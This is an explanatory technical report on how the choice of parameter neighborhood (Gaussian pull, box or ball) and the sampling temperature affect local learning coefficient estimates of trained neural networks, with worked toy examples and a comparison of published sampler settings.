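# How the choice of parameter neighborhood changes local measurements of trained neural networks

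## What is measured near a trained network

A local measurement of a trained neural network describes how its error changes when its weights change slightly. Researchers sample many weight settings near the trained weights and record how much worse the network performs at each one. They use the results to estimate how complex the network is, to find out which other solutions are nearby, and to judge whether two separately trained networks lie in one connected region of good solutions. All of these uses require a rule for which settings count as nearby, and different rules can give different results for the same network.

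### Weights, loss and redundancy

A neural network turns an input into an output using a long list of adjustable numbers, its weights. If there are d of them, one setting of the weights is a point in d-dimensional space, and d reaches into the billions for large language models. The loss L(w) measures how badly the network with weights w predicts its data. Training usually starts at a random point, takes small steps that tend to lower the loss, and ends at a point w*, the trained weights. The training loss averages over the n training examples, while the population loss averages over the whole distribution they came from. The theory is mostly about the population loss, but a computer can only evaluate the training loss.

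In a textbook model, such as a straight line fitted to scattered points, one setting is best and every move away from it raises the loss. In a neural network, many nearby settings compute the same function or nearly the same one. *From Global to Local* (Hitchcock and Hoogland, 2025) gives several reasons. A common type of unit, the ReLU, passes positive signals through and turns negative ones into zero. Doubling the weights into such a unit and halving the weights out of it leaves the output unchanged. If a unit never switches on for any input in the data, its outgoing weights can take any value. If two units have identical incoming weights, only the sum of their outgoing weights matters. This rescaling works everywhere in weight space, but silent units and identical units exist only at particular settings or for particular data. The weights of some trained networks can therefore vary in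 far more ways, with little or no change in output, than those of other networks of the same size.

Statisticians call a model with this kind of redundancy singular. The mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed singular learning theory, which provides a way to measure the redundancy around a given point.

### The volume law

Let B be a ball around w* in which no weight setting has a lower loss than w*. For a small tolerance ε, let V(ε) be the volume of the settings in B whose loss exceeds L(w*) by less than ε. This volume measures how much room there is for nearly optimal weights. It usually shrinks as ε goes to zero, at a rate that depends on the redundancy.

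If the loss is an ordinary quadratic bowl, the low-loss region has a width proportional to √ε in each of the d directions, so V(ε) is proportional to ε^(d/2). For singular models the law is more general. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, adapt it from Watanabe's work to the surroundings of a single point:

V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (log 1/ε)^(m−1)  as ε → 0

The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient, or LLC. The whole number m is the multiplicity. In the simplest cases it equals 1, and the logarithm drops out. The constant c depends on how steeply the loss rises within the region. *Almost Bayesian* (Hennick and De Baerdemacker, 2025) writes the LLC as the limit of log(V(aε)/V(ε)) / log a as ε → 0, for any fixed a between 0 and 1, so c cancels in the ratio.

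The LLC of the quadratic bowl is d/2, half the number of weights, and redundancy lowers it. Lau and colleagues also interpret the LLC in terms of information. When m is 1, halving an already small tolerance requires λ more bits of precision in the weights, so the weights of a network with a low LLC need little precision.

The LLC also matters in Bayesian statistics, where data turn an initial distribution over the weights (the prior) into an updated one (the posterior). *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (Cullen, Estan-Ruiz et al., 2026) uses the fact that between two basins (connected pieces of a low-loss region) with comparable training loss, the one with the smaller LLC has the larger share of the posterior once n is large enough. Whether ordinary training also tends to reach basins with a smaller LLC is a separate question, on which the evidence is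 empirical. When Lau and colleagues trained ResNet18, an image classifier, with higher learning rates, smaller batches or more momentum, the estimated LLC went down and test accuracy went up, even though most of the runs had reached a training loss of about zero.

### An example with three weights

The following loss is an invented illustration with hand arithmetic, not a published experiment. It has three weights x, y and z, and its excess over the minimum is

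K = a x²/2 + b y⁴

with a and b positive. The weight z does not appear, so the network does not use it. Let w* be the origin and let the neighborhood be the box in which each weight runs from −1 to 1.

To find the volume where K is below ε, substitute x = √(2ε/a) · u and y = (ε/b)^(1/4) · v. The condition K < ε becomes u² + v⁴ < 1, which no longer contains ε. That shape has an area of about 3.50, and z contributes its full length of 2, so for small ε

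V(ε) ≈ 2 · 3.50 · √(2/a) · b^(−1/4) · ε^(3/4)

The LLC is 3/4. The quadratic weight adds 1/2, the quartic weight adds 1/4 and the unused weight adds 0. Dividing the tolerance by 16 divides the volume by 8; in a quadratic bowl with three weights, it would divide the volume by 64. Raising a from 1 to 100 makes the region ten times thinner at every tolerance but does not change the exponent.

In this example, the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, has rank 1 at the origin, because the second derivative of y⁴ is zero there. Muta and Imaizumi (2026) prove in *Singularity-Induced Local Complexity for High-Dimensional Learning Models* that the rank of the Hessian at a local minimum is at most twice the LLC. Here the rank is 1 and twice the LLC is 1.5. The two differ because the quartic weight adds to the LLC but not to the rank.

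In real networks, the redundant directions rarely align with single weights. *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion* (Watanabe, 2012) analyzes a neural network with three weights whose excess loss is (w₁w₂ + w₃)² + w₁²w₂⁴. Its coefficient is again 3/4, but calculating it takes four separate changes of variables. Exact calculation is infeasible for large networks outside a few special families, so researchers estimate the LLC by sampling.

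### From a volume to an average loss

Measuring a volume in a million dimensions is not practical, but averaging a loss is. The sampling methods draw weights from a tempered distribution,

p(w) ∝ φ(w) · exp(−τ L(w))

The factor φ(w) is the neighborhood, which may be a hard cutoff, equal to 1 inside a region and 0 outside, or a smooth weighting. The number τ is the inverse temperature, often written as nβ. A larger τ concentrates the draws more strongly where the loss is lowest.

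The neighborhood keeps the measurement local, but a redundant network also needs some confinement for the average to exist. In the three-weight example, a constant φ over all of space would give every value of z equal weight from minus infinity to infinity, which no probability distribution can do.

The link to the LLC takes one step. Suppose the volume law holds with m = 1. The amount of volume with excess loss close to e is then proportional to e^(λ−1), and the tempered distribution multiplies it by exp(−τe). The average of e under that product is exactly λ/τ. Multiplying by τ recovers the exponent:

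LLC estimate = τ · (E[L(w)] − L(w*))

In the three-weight example, the x term contributes an average excess loss of 1/(2τ), the y term contributes 1/(4τ), and z contributes nothing. At τ = 10,000, the average excess loss is 0.000075, and multiplying it by τ gives an estimate of 0.75.

This argument assumes the population loss. The training loss has noise from the finite set of examples, and this noise determines which temperature to use. Watanabe proves that when β shrinks like 1/log n, the average of n times the excess training loss equals λ/β, plus a random term of size √(λ/(2β)), plus a remainder that stays bounded. The excess is the training loss minus its value at the parameters that minimize the population loss. The λ/β term outgrows the others only if β goes to zero, but τ = nβ must keep growing for the draws to close in on the minimum. Setting β = 1/log n meets both conditions and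 gives a τ of about 72,000 for a million examples.

Convergence is slow because the error depends on log n. When the model can represent the true distribution exactly, Watanabe's bound implies that an LLC of 3/4 estimated from a million examples can have a random error with a standard deviation of up to about 0.16, excluding the bounded remainder. The relative error from this term is much smaller for networks with an LLC in the thousands.

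Lau and colleagues use Watanabe's temperature, while other work tunes it. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) tunes step size, confinement strength and nβ, and its main test is whether the loss rises from its starting value and levels off during sampling.

### Drawing the weights

The usual sampler is stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, or SGLD, which Max Welling and Yee Whye Teh introduced in 2011. It starts at w* and repeats one update:

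w(t+1) = w(t) + (h/2) · [ −τ g(w(t)) + c(w(t)) ] + √h · η(t)

Here h is the step size, g is the gradient of the loss on a small random batch of examples, and η(t) is fresh Gaussian noise with variance 1 in every coordinate. The gradient pushes the weights back toward low loss while the noise spreads them out. After enough small steps, these two effects balance, and the visited points approximately follow the tempered distribution.

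The remaining term in the update is the confinement term, c(w). It equals the gradient of log φ(w) and is the only part of the update that depends on how the neighborhood is defined. With a Gaussian pull, c(w) points toward w* and grows with distance from w*. With a weight decay prior, it points toward zero. With a hard wall, c(w) is zero inside the region, and steps that would cross the wall need a separate rule.

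The researcher discards the start of the chain, averages the loss over the rest, subtracts L(w*) and multiplies by τ. Lau and colleagues tested the procedure on deep linear networks, which are stacks of weight matrices with no nonlinear units between them. A single matrix could compute the same function as such a network, but in the network many different weight settings give the same loss, and the coefficient is known from theory. They ran chains of 10,000 to 50,000 steps, kept the last tenth, and got estimates close to the theoretical values for networks of up to 100 million weights.

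That is good evidence that the procedure can work, but Hitchcock and Hoogland point out that the theoretical value in that test was the smallest coefficient over all optimal settings. It is therefore only a lower bound on the LLC at the randomly generated settings where the sampling took place. Their own benchmark uses settings whose individual coefficients are known.

### Why the neighborhood has to be small enough

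As excess loss goes to zero, the choice of neighborhood does not affect the exponent λ, provided the neighborhood is small enough. Lin (2010), in *Ideal-Theoretic Strategies for Asymptotic Approximation of Marginal Likelihood Integrals*, proves that every point has a region around it in which multiplying by a smooth weighting, positive at that point, leaves λ unchanged. If the region is small enough that the weighting stays between two positive constants, the weighted volume lies between two fixed multiples of V(ε), and a fixed multiple changes c but not λ. The same reasoning covers shape, since a small ball fits inside a box and the box fits inside a larger ball. The point must lie in the interior, however. Lin gives an example in which λ at a boundary point depends on the boundary.

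Muta and Imaizumi define the LLC as the limit of the coefficient of a ball around w* as the ball's radius goes to zero, and they show that this limit always exists.

The condition matters because the coefficient of a larger region is the smallest of the coefficients at the optimal points it contains, as Lin also proves. Volumes near different points add up, and as ε goes to zero, a piece that shrinks like ε^(1/4) becomes much larger than one that shrinks like ε^(1/2). Almost all of the volume therefore comes from near the most degenerate point, meaning the one with the lowest coefficient.

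The loss x²y⁴ illustrates this in two dimensions. Lau and colleagues use it as an example of an LLC of 1/4 at the origin. This report adds the off-center starting point, w* = (0, 1), and the two boxes that follow. Near w*, y⁴ is roughly 1, so the loss is roughly x² and the LLC is 1/2.

| Box around w* | Optimal points inside | Volume for small ε | Coefficient of the box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-width 0.5 | Only the line x = 0 | About 2.7 · ε^(1/2) | 1/2 |
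| Half-width 1.5 | The lines x = 0 and y = 0 | About 9.8 · ε^(1/4) | 1/4 |

The point w* is the same in both rows. The wider box reaches the line y = 0, where the loss is much flatter, and a sampler that explores the whole box at a high inverse temperature spends nearly all of its time near that line. Its estimate therefore approaches 1/4, which is the correct value for the box but not for w*.

Deep linear networks have the same structure. Hitchcock and Hoogland generate two kinds of optimal settings for these networks, which they call special and generic. At special settings, many pieces of the optimal set meet and the LLC is as low as it can be, while generic settings are less degenerate on average. If a neighborhood around a generic setting is wide enough to include a special one, it has the special setting's lower coefficient.

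The formal definition of the estimate, as Hitchcock and Hoogland restate it, excludes such cases by requiring that the neighborhood be bounded, contain no setting with a lower loss than w*, and contain no setting with equal loss and a smaller coefficient. Under these requirements and some technical conditions, the estimate is unbiased in the limit of many examples. If w* is a local minimum of the population loss, a small enough ball around it meets all three requirements. It meets the third because a tiny ball around a neighboring optimal point fits inside the ball around w*, and so cannot contain more low-loss volume than the larger ball.

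However, trained weights may not be at a local minimum, since training can stop early or settle where the loss is still falling slowly. Lau and colleagues report that chains sometimes reach points with a lower loss than their starting point, which can make the estimate negative, although a volume exponent cannot be negative. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, a 2026 paper on agents that learn from reward, therefore interprets the estimate as an approximate LLC only near a local minimum.

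### Finite temperature, finite radius, finite chains

The theorems fix a neighborhood and then let the excess loss go to zero. A real measurement uses one temperature, one radius and one chain length, and at those values the choice of neighborhood can change the result considerably.

In the three-weight example with a = b = 1 and τ = 10,000, x spreads over about 0.01 and y over about 0.06 when only the loss limits them. In the box of half-width 1, the estimate is 0.75, which is correct. In a box of half-width 0.03, the walls restrict y much more tightly than the loss does, so the quartic term contributes almost nothing and the estimate drops to about 0.49. The draws for y are then prior-dominated, meaning that the loss has little effect on where they fall. The narrow box is adequate in the limit of large τ and also gives 0.75 at τ = 100 million, but reaching that τ on Watanabe's temperature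 schedule would take about two billion training examples.

A neighborhood can therefore be too small for the temperature or too large for the point being measured. In a network with millions of weights, these problems can appear at different radii in different directions, so a single radius may not suit all of them. Chain length also limits the measurement, because a sampler that stops early may never reach a degenerate point inside its neighborhood.

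Common practice also departs from the theorem in a more basic way, by using an unbounded neighborhood, because the Gaussian confinement that Lau and colleagues introduced never falls to zero. They conjecture that the coefficient it yields equals the LLC under certain conditions on the confinement's strength, and leave the exact conditions to later work. Hitchcock and Hoogland, who use the same confinement, say that a central open problem in explaining why these estimates work is what determines a chain's "effective support", the region it covers in practice.

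## A Gaussian pull toward the trained weights

The usual way to keep a sampler near the trained weights w* is a Gaussian pull, which has one setting, the localization strength γ. For a quadratic loss, an exact formula gives the effect of γ on the estimate and shows when the estimate mostly reflects the pull rather than the network.

### From a ball to a Gaussian

Lau and colleagues first wrote down an idealized estimator that uses the small ball from the LLC's definition. It starts from the local free energy, which is minus the logarithm of the integral of exp(−n L(w)) φ(w) over the ball, with L the training loss. For large n this quantity is close to n L(w*) + λ log n, so subtracting the first term and dividing by log n leaves λ. For a large network the integral is out of reach, and a sampler restricted to the ball would have to respect its boundary at every step. They therefore replaced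 the ball with a Gaussian centered on w*:

p(w) ∝ exp( −τ L(w) − (γ/2) ‖w − w*‖² )

Here ‖w − w*‖ is the straight-line distance from the trained weights. Before the loss has any effect, each coordinate has variance 1/γ and standard deviation r = 1/√γ. The confinement term in the SGLD update becomes

c(w) = −γ (w − w*)

The pull toward the trained weights is the force of a spring with stiffness γ. Computing it takes one subtraction and one multiplication per weight, and there is no boundary to check.

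Notation varies between papers. Lau and colleagues write γ for both the radius of the ball and the stiffness of the Gaussian, so a larger γ means a wider ball but a tighter Gaussian. *Statistical Learning Analysis of Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2026), which studies networks trained to satisfy physical equations, also uses γ for both. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* instead describes the Gaussian by its variance, 1/γ.

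The radius r describes a single coordinate, and squared displacements add up across coordinates. If the loss is flat in a million directions and γ = 1, a typical draw lies about 1,000 units from w*.

### The estimate for a quadratic loss

Suppose the loss near w* is a quadratic bowl. Choose axes along the eigenvectors of the Hessian, and let μ₁, …, μ_d be the curvatures along them. The excess loss is then ½ Σ μᵢxᵢ², where xᵢ is the displacement along axis i. The Gaussian pull has the same stiffness in every direction, so it looks the same in these axes, and the sampled density is

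p(x) ∝ exp( −½ Σ (τμᵢ + γ) xᵢ² )

Each xᵢ is an independent Gaussian with variance 1/(τμᵢ + γ), and the average excess loss is ½ Σ μᵢ/(τμᵢ + γ). Multiplying by τ and writing γ as 1/r² gives

LLC estimate = ½ Σ τr²μᵢ / (1 + τr²μᵢ)

Every direction with positive curvature contributes something between 0 and ½. A direction whose curvature equals γ/τ contributes exactly ¼.

When τr²μ is small in every direction, the draws are prior-dominated. The denominators are close to 1, so the estimate is about (τr²/2) Σ μᵢ, which is τ/(2γ) times the trace of the Hessian. It therefore depends on how steep the bowl is, and doubling γ halves it. Lau and colleagues derive nearly the same expression, ½σ² times the trace, for a flatness measure from PAC-Bayes theory, which bounds the test error of randomly perturbed networks. When the pull is too strong, their own estimator is about τ times this measure with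 σ² = r². They object to the measure because it assumes a Gaussian distribution of weights, while the true distribution around a singular minimum is not Gaussian.

When τr²μ is large in k directions and close to zero in the rest, the estimate is k/2, the LLC of a quadratic loss with k curved directions, and no longer depends on γ. A hard box has the same two regimes, with a different curve between them.

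If some of a network's curvatures are above γ/τ and others are below it, the estimate is a soft count of the directions with curvature above this threshold. In a quadratic bowl, the estimate depends on τ and γ only through their ratio, so doubling both narrows the draws by a factor of √2 but leaves the estimate unchanged.

The same device appeared earlier in influence functions, which predict how a model would change if one training example counted for more or less. The classical formula inverts the Hessian, which is impossible when some curvatures are zero, so practitioners first add a constant to every curvature. Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, point out that this "dampening" amounts to adding a quadratic penalty centered on w*, which is the Gaussian pull.

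### The three-weight example at several strengths

The table shows the formula's results for the x direction of the earlier example, K = a x²/2 + b y⁴, at τ = 10,000. It also shows the contribution of the quartic direction y, calculated from a separate integral with b = 1. These are hand calculations, not published measurements.

| γ | r | x, with a = 1 | x, with a = 100 | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
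| 1 | 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.249 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.495 | 0.500 | 0.180 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.250 | 0.495 | 0.0003 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.250 | below 0.0001 |

As before, the correct contributions are 1/2 for x and 1/4 for y, and the unused weight z contributes nothing.

At γ = 100, the contribution from the x direction is still nearly correct, but the contribution from the quartic direction has lost more than a quarter of its value. A quartic loss is very flat near its minimum, so a weaker pull can override it. Once the pull dominates, the quadratic contribution falls like 1/γ and the quartic one like 1/γ².

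The two x columns have the same LLC, but at γ = 1,000,000 their estimates differ by a factor of about 50, because an estimate dominated by the prior measures how steep the loss is. At γ = 10,000 and a = 1, the total is 0.25, which would be a plausible LLC for some other loss, so the error can't be detected from the total alone.

Lau and colleagues warn that too large a γ can overwhelm the gradient of the loss, and they recommend values from 1 to 10 when sampling goes wrong. In this example, that range gives totals of 0.741 to 0.749 at τ = 10,000, close to the correct 0.75. But the advice depends on τ being large. At τ = 10 and γ = 10, the x direction with a = 1 contributes only 0.25.

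Even a weak pull can affect the estimate. In *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes*, Cai (2026) tests samplers at τ = 10,000 and r = 2 on the losses u² and u²v², which both have an LLC of 1/2. For u², the pull changes almost nothing. The loss u²v² is zero along both axes, so only the pull limits how far the draws spread along them, and the radius enters through the logarithm in the volume law. A hand calculation for this loss gives an estimate of about 0.43 at r = 2 and 0.41 at r = 1. Cai also notes that the target at this temperature is below 1/2.

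### Trained weights on a slope

The quadratic formula assumes that w* is the bottom of the bowl. Cai works out the opposite case, an exactly linear loss with gradient g and no curvature at all. The draws then form a Gaussian of radius r whose center has slid downhill from w* by τr²g, and the estimate is

−τ² r² ‖g‖²

On a slope with constant gradient g, the estimate is negative, and its size depends on the radius, which shrinks as the strength of the pull, γ, increases. With ‖g‖ = 0.01 and τ = 1,000, the estimate is −100 at γ = 1 and −1 at γ = 100. Cai prefers a statistic that doesn't require subtracting L(w*), τ² times the variance of the loss, but on the same slope it equals +τ²r²‖g‖², which also depends on the radius r. Cai concludes that the radius is part of what such a probe measures.

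Lau and colleagues suggest a larger γ as one remedy for negative estimates. This can work if the chain has moved to a distant region of lower loss, but it helps less when the trained weights lie on a slope. Under a strong pull, the curvature adds (τ/2γ) times the trace of the Hessian to the estimate, and the slope subtracts τ²‖g‖²/γ. Both terms shrink like 1/γ, so a stronger pull moves a negative estimate closer to zero without changing its sign. Lowering τ can change the sign, because the slope term has one more factor of τ than the curvature term.

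Lau and colleagues report that the estimate can be negative even when w* is a local minimum of the training loss. *Statistical Learning Analysis of Physics-Informed Neural Networks* argues that it must be positive in that case. This would hold for a ball in which no setting has a lower loss than w*, but it does not follow for a Gaussian, which also gives weight to settings far outside that ball, where the loss may be lower.

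### A fixed pull does not stay local as τ grows

With a sampler, we take the excess loss to zero by raising τ while keeping the neighborhood fixed. If the neighborhood is a ball, every draw stays inside it however large τ becomes. A Gaussian is positive everywhere, so a distant optimum always keeps some weight, and raising τ can increase that weight relative to the weight around w*.

Take a second optimum with the same loss as w*, at distance D, whose coefficient is lower by δ. By the volume law with m = 1, the factor exp(−τ(L − L(w*))) gives the surroundings of w* a total weight proportional to τ^(−λ), and those of the second optimum a weight proportional to τ^(−(λ−δ)). The Gaussian multiplies the second weight by exp(−γD²/2). Leaving out constants, the ratio of the second weight to the first is

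τ^δ · exp(−γD²/2)

The penalty for distance is fixed, while the advantage of degeneracy grows with τ. The two balance at

log τ = γD² / (2δ)

With D² = 4, γ = 100 and δ = 10, the balance is at log τ = 20, or τ of about 485 million. Watanabe's schedule would reach that value with about 11 billion training examples. Beyond this point, the estimate drops abruptly from λ to λ − 10, because raising τ by 50% multiplies the ratio by about 58.

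At γ = 5 the same two optima balance at log τ = 1, or τ ≈ 2.7. A pull in the range that Lau and colleagues recommend would then do almost nothing to keep the chain from moving to the second optimum, if the chain had time to find it. In practice many chains are too short to find it, so some of the localization may come from the length of the chain.

A distant optimum dominates the estimate at a smaller τ if its loss is lower than the loss at w*. If it is lower by Δ, the loss term favors the distant optimum by a factor of exp(τΔ), which balances the Gaussian penalty near τ = γD²/(2Δ). With γ = 100, D² = 4 and Δ = 0.001, this gives τ = 200,000. Above this value, the estimate becomes strongly negative because it still subtracts the higher loss at w*.

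So at fixed γ, the limit of large τ describes the best and most degenerate optimum anywhere in weight space. Cai notes more generally that the limit is local only if the draws also stay concentrated in the intended region. No fixed γ can keep the limit local when a more degenerate optimum of equal loss exists elsewhere, which limits the conjecture by Lau and colleagues that the Gaussian version yields the LLC for suitable γ.

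One solution is to let γ grow with τ. It has to grow faster than log τ to suppress distant optima, but more slowly than τ to leave a quadratic direction undistorted, and more slowly than √τ for a quartic direction. Setting γ = (log τ)² meets all of these conditions once τ is large enough. This is a heuristic, not a theorem, and τ may have to be very large. At τ = 10,000, γ is 85, and the y direction of the three-weight example still contributes 0.19 instead of 0.25.

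The tests by Lau and colleagues on deep linear networks do not show whether the Gaussian measures a local quantity. Their reference value was the smallest coefficient over all optimal settings, so a sampler that had drifted to more degenerate settings would also match it. The generic settings of Hitchcock and Hoogland can distinguish a sampler that drifted from one that stayed near the trained weights. Computing the coefficients of these settings requires solving a series of constrained integer optimization problems, which limits this part of their benchmark to networks of up to about 10,000 weights.

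### One network, many estimates

Cullen and colleagues trained a single model and estimated its LLC repeatedly to test the effect of γ, changing only γ and the sampler's step size. The estimates differed by orders of magnitude. They describe a log-linear relationship between γ and the estimate at several step sizes and attribute it to the volume of available weights growing exponentially as the pull weakens.

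The quadratic formula gives a simpler explanation. When the prior dominates, the estimate is proportional to 1/γ, so its log-log plot is a straight line with slope −1. When the loss confines every curved direction, the slope is 0. Mixtures of the two regimes give slopes in between, and a quadratic bowl cannot produce a slope steeper than −1. If "log-linear" instead meant that the logarithm of the estimate falls linearly with γ, the decay would be exponential, which a quadratic bowl cannot produce over a wide range of γ.

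Cullen and colleagues don't report a numerical slope, so their results can be compared only with these limits. In a quadratic bowl, a tenfold change in γ changes the estimate at most tenfold. Variation over several orders of magnitude therefore requires an equally wide range of γ, a loss with important higher-order terms, or a contribution from the sampler. The sampler could contribute because Cullen and colleagues also varied the step size, and the formula assumes that the chain has reached its target distribution.

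In their main experiments, Cullen and colleagues used τ = 30 and γ = 5, which puts the curvature threshold γ/τ at about 0.17. The task was modular addition, on which networks often show grokking, meaning that they fit the training examples early and only much later begin to answer new ones correctly. If all draws had been prior-dominated, the LLC estimate would have been τ/(2γ) = 3 times the trace of the Hessian throughout training. Cullen and colleagues also tracked the trace, averaging over 100 training runs. The estimate and the trace moved together until the end of the grokking phase, after which the estimate kept falling while the trace rose.

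A sampler dominated by the prior would produce the early agreement, though other explanations also fit. The later divergence is harder to explain if the estimates were only a curvature sum, so it is some evidence that they contained more. The evidence would be stronger if the same divergence appeared at several values of γ.

Cullen and colleagues conclude from the sweep that comparing an estimate with a theoretical LLC is difficult, and that comparing estimates with one another requires identical sampler settings. Their theory predicts an LLC of K(3p − 1)/2 for a network with K hidden units trained on addition modulo p. They therefore tested whether the estimate grows linearly with K and with p, not whether it matches the predicted value.

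They also advise raising τ before adding any localization, because the Gaussian changes the distribution being sampled. In a quadratic bowl, raising τ tightens the draws along curved directions and brings the estimate closer to the number of those directions, but the spread along flat directions stays at r at any τ. Raising τ also strengthens the advantage of distant, more degenerate optima, so it cannot fully replace the Gaussian pull.

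### How researchers choose τ and γ

*Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* (Chen and Murfet, 2025) gives the most developed theory of what τ does in a language model. The paper breaks the distribution of text into modes, which are patterns of association between a context and what follows it. Common pairs of adjacent words form strong modes, and rare pairs form weak ones. Dropping all modes weaker than some cutoff leaves a simplified distribution of text.

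Their theorem compares LLC estimates on the full and the simplified distributions. Suppose the difference between the two changes the gradient of the loss by less than A and the loss itself by less than B. With a constant step size, and up to small corrections, the two estimates then differ with high probability by less than

τQA / (γ/τ − M) + 2τB

where Q bounds the slope of the loss and M bounds how fast its gradient changes. Lowering τ makes the bound smaller, so the estimate can tolerate a coarser simplification. Raising τ lets rarer patterns count. Chen and Murfet accordingly describe the inverse temperature as a resolution dial. They also suggest a reason why estimates can look stable at weights that do not minimize the population loss: the weights may be much closer to a minimum for the modes the model has learned. They say that this does not completely resolve the puzzle.

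The bound requires M < γ/τ, so every curvature must be below the threshold. In the quadratic formula, τr²μ is then below 1 in every direction, and each direction contributes less than ¼. For a bowl, the whole estimate is then within a factor of two of the prior-dominated curvature sum. The theorem therefore covers the regime in which the estimate is furthest from a count of constrained directions.

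Chen and Murfet check this condition against their settings for Pythia-6.9B, a language model with 6.9 billion weights. With τ = 10 and γ = 300, M would have to be below 30. They found no published curvature estimates for large transformers, but cite a maximum of 150 for a small image classifier. Halving τ and doubling γ would raise the limit to 120.

The published settings cover an enormous range:

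| Source and network | τ | γ | r | Threshold γ/τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lau and colleagues, deep linear networks | 8,700 to 72,000 | 1 | 1 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 |
| Cai, two toy losses | 10,000 | 0.25 | 2 | 0.000025 |
| Cullen and colleagues, modular addition | 30 | 5 | 0.45 | 0.17 |
| Chen and Murfet, Pythia-6.9B | 10 | 300 | 0.058 | 30 |

The thresholds differ by a factor of about two million. They are not directly comparable, because the networks differ in the scale of their weights and losses, but they show that LLC estimates can count very different sets of directions. The low values of τ also depart from Watanabe's schedule. Chen and Murfet justify this by noting that Watanabe's theorem allows β to be any constant multiple of 1/log n, and that SGLD behaves better at other temperatures. That argument concerns the limit of many examples, whereas with a million examples, τ = 10 is about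 7,000 times smaller than the value Watanabe's temperature gives.

Researchers often choose γ based on whether the sampler runs smoothly. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025) uses γ = 1 in four experiments and γ = 5 in a fifth, with chains of 400 to 2,000 steps, after tuning the sampler for numerical stability. The chain has to be stable, but its stability does not show which side of the threshold the important curvatures are on, because a chain strongly dominated by the prior can also be very stable.

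Influence measurements have a better test, because researchers can retrain the model and check the predictions. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) reports a sweep on a small model of β from 10 to 10,000 and γ from 0.01 to 1,000,000, a γ range that takes r from 10 down to 0.001. Predicted influence correlated best with the effect of retraining without individual examples at the selected values, β = 1,000 and γ = 5,000, and the correlation changed smoothly across the sweep. These results justify the setting for predicting influence on that model, but not for estimating an LLC.

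Kreer and colleagues found that their influence scores predicted retraining about equally well over a wide range of settings. But they write that "we currently lack a rigorous understanding of how to choose" the inverse temperature and localization strength. They also note that both parameters help define the distribution being studied. More computing time reduces the sampling error for a given pair of values, but it cannot show that those values are a better choice than others.

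A practical check for comparisons within one training run is to repeat the measurement at several radii. Cai did this with the variance statistic on five training runs of a small network that classifies handwritten digits. At the main radius, the statistic fell and then rose in all five runs. Across four radii, 19 of the 20 combinations of run and radius met the criterion of an early drop and a late rise.

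## Hard boxes and balls

A hard neighborhood has a wall. Every weight setting inside the wall counts equally, and settings outside it do not count at all. A box limits how far each weight may move from its trained value, and a ball limits the total distance from w*:

box: |wᵢ − wᵢ*| ≤ h for every weight i

ball: ‖w − w*‖ ≤ R

In this section, h is the half-width of the box, not the sampler's step size. The box and the ball are both bounded, as the formal definition of the LLC estimate requires. The Gaussian pull is not bounded, but in networks with many weights it often gives nearly the same result as a ball. Numbers below without a cited source are hand calculations.

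### One quadratic direction in a box

Take a single weight with excess loss ½μx², and rescale it to s = x√(τμ). Inside the box the draws have density proportional to exp(−s²/2), and the walls stand at s = ±c, where

c = h√(τμ)

The number c is the half-width in units of the spread that the loss alone would allow. Let φ be the standard normal density and Φ its cumulative probability. Integrating by parts, the integral of s²φ(s) from −c to c is 2Φ(c) − 1 − 2cφ(c). Dividing by the total probability 2Φ(c) − 1 gives the average of s², and half of that average is the direction's contribution to the LLC estimate:

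½ − c φ(c) / (2Φ(c) − 1)

For a fair comparison, the Gaussian pull should have the same variance as the box before the loss has any effect. A uniform draw from −h to h has variance h²/3, so r = h/√3. The Gaussian formula from the previous section then becomes ½c²/(3 + c²).

| c | Box | Gaussian of equal variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.040 | 0.038 |
| 1 | 0.146 | 0.125 |
| 2 | 0.387 | 0.286 |
| 3 | 0.487 | 0.375 |
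| 5 | 0.500 | 0.446 |

For small c both contributions are close to c²/6, because the prior dominates the draws and only their variance matters. For larger c the box's contribution approaches ½ much faster, because the box only cuts off the tails, which hold 0.3% of the probability at c = 3, while the Gaussian pulls every draw toward w* and so narrows the whole distribution. The Gaussian's shortfall from ½ shrinks like 1/c², and the box's shrinks roughly like exp(−c²/2). To reach 0.487, a Gaussian would have to be about 3.5 times as wide as the one that matches the box at c = 3.

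The box also separates steep directions from flat ones more sharply than the Gaussian does. As curvature increases, a direction's contribution rises from 10% to 90% of its final value over a 19-fold range of curvature with the box and an 81-fold range with the Gaussian.

In the three-weight example, the box of half-width 0.03 gave an estimate of 0.49 instead of 0.75. The quadratic weight has c = 3 in this box and contributes 0.487, so almost all of the error comes from the quartic weight.

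### Directions that mix many weights

The box formula assumes that the curved direction lines up with a single weight. In a real network, moving along a sharply curved direction usually changes many weights at once, which removes most of the box's advantage.

If the direction spreads evenly over a large number of weights, a displacement along it is the sum of many small independent terms, one from each weight. By the central limit theorem, that sum is close to Gaussian with variance h²/3, even though each weight is uniformly distributed. The direction's contribution therefore follows the Gaussian column of the table, and at c = 3 it is about 0.375 rather than 0.487. The argument holds when such directions are few compared with the number of weights.

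A ball is the same in every direction. If a point is drawn uniformly from a d-dimensional ball of radius R, each coordinate has variance R²/(d + 2), and for large d its distribution is close to Gaussian. A ball therefore affects a few curved directions much as a Gaussian pull with γ = d/R² would.

With many curved directions a ball differs in one respect, because it limits the sum of all squared displacements. If the loss holds half of the directions tightly, the other half can take up the unused distance, and their variance doubles. For large d, a ball acts approximately like a Gaussian whose γ solves

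Σ 1/(τμᵢ + γ) = R²

When the loss alone keeps the draws well inside the ball, this equation has no positive solution and the ball's boundary has almost no effect. So the stiffness of an equivalent pull depends on the network, and two networks measured in balls of equal radius may have different curvature thresholds.

### Size and shape in a million dimensions

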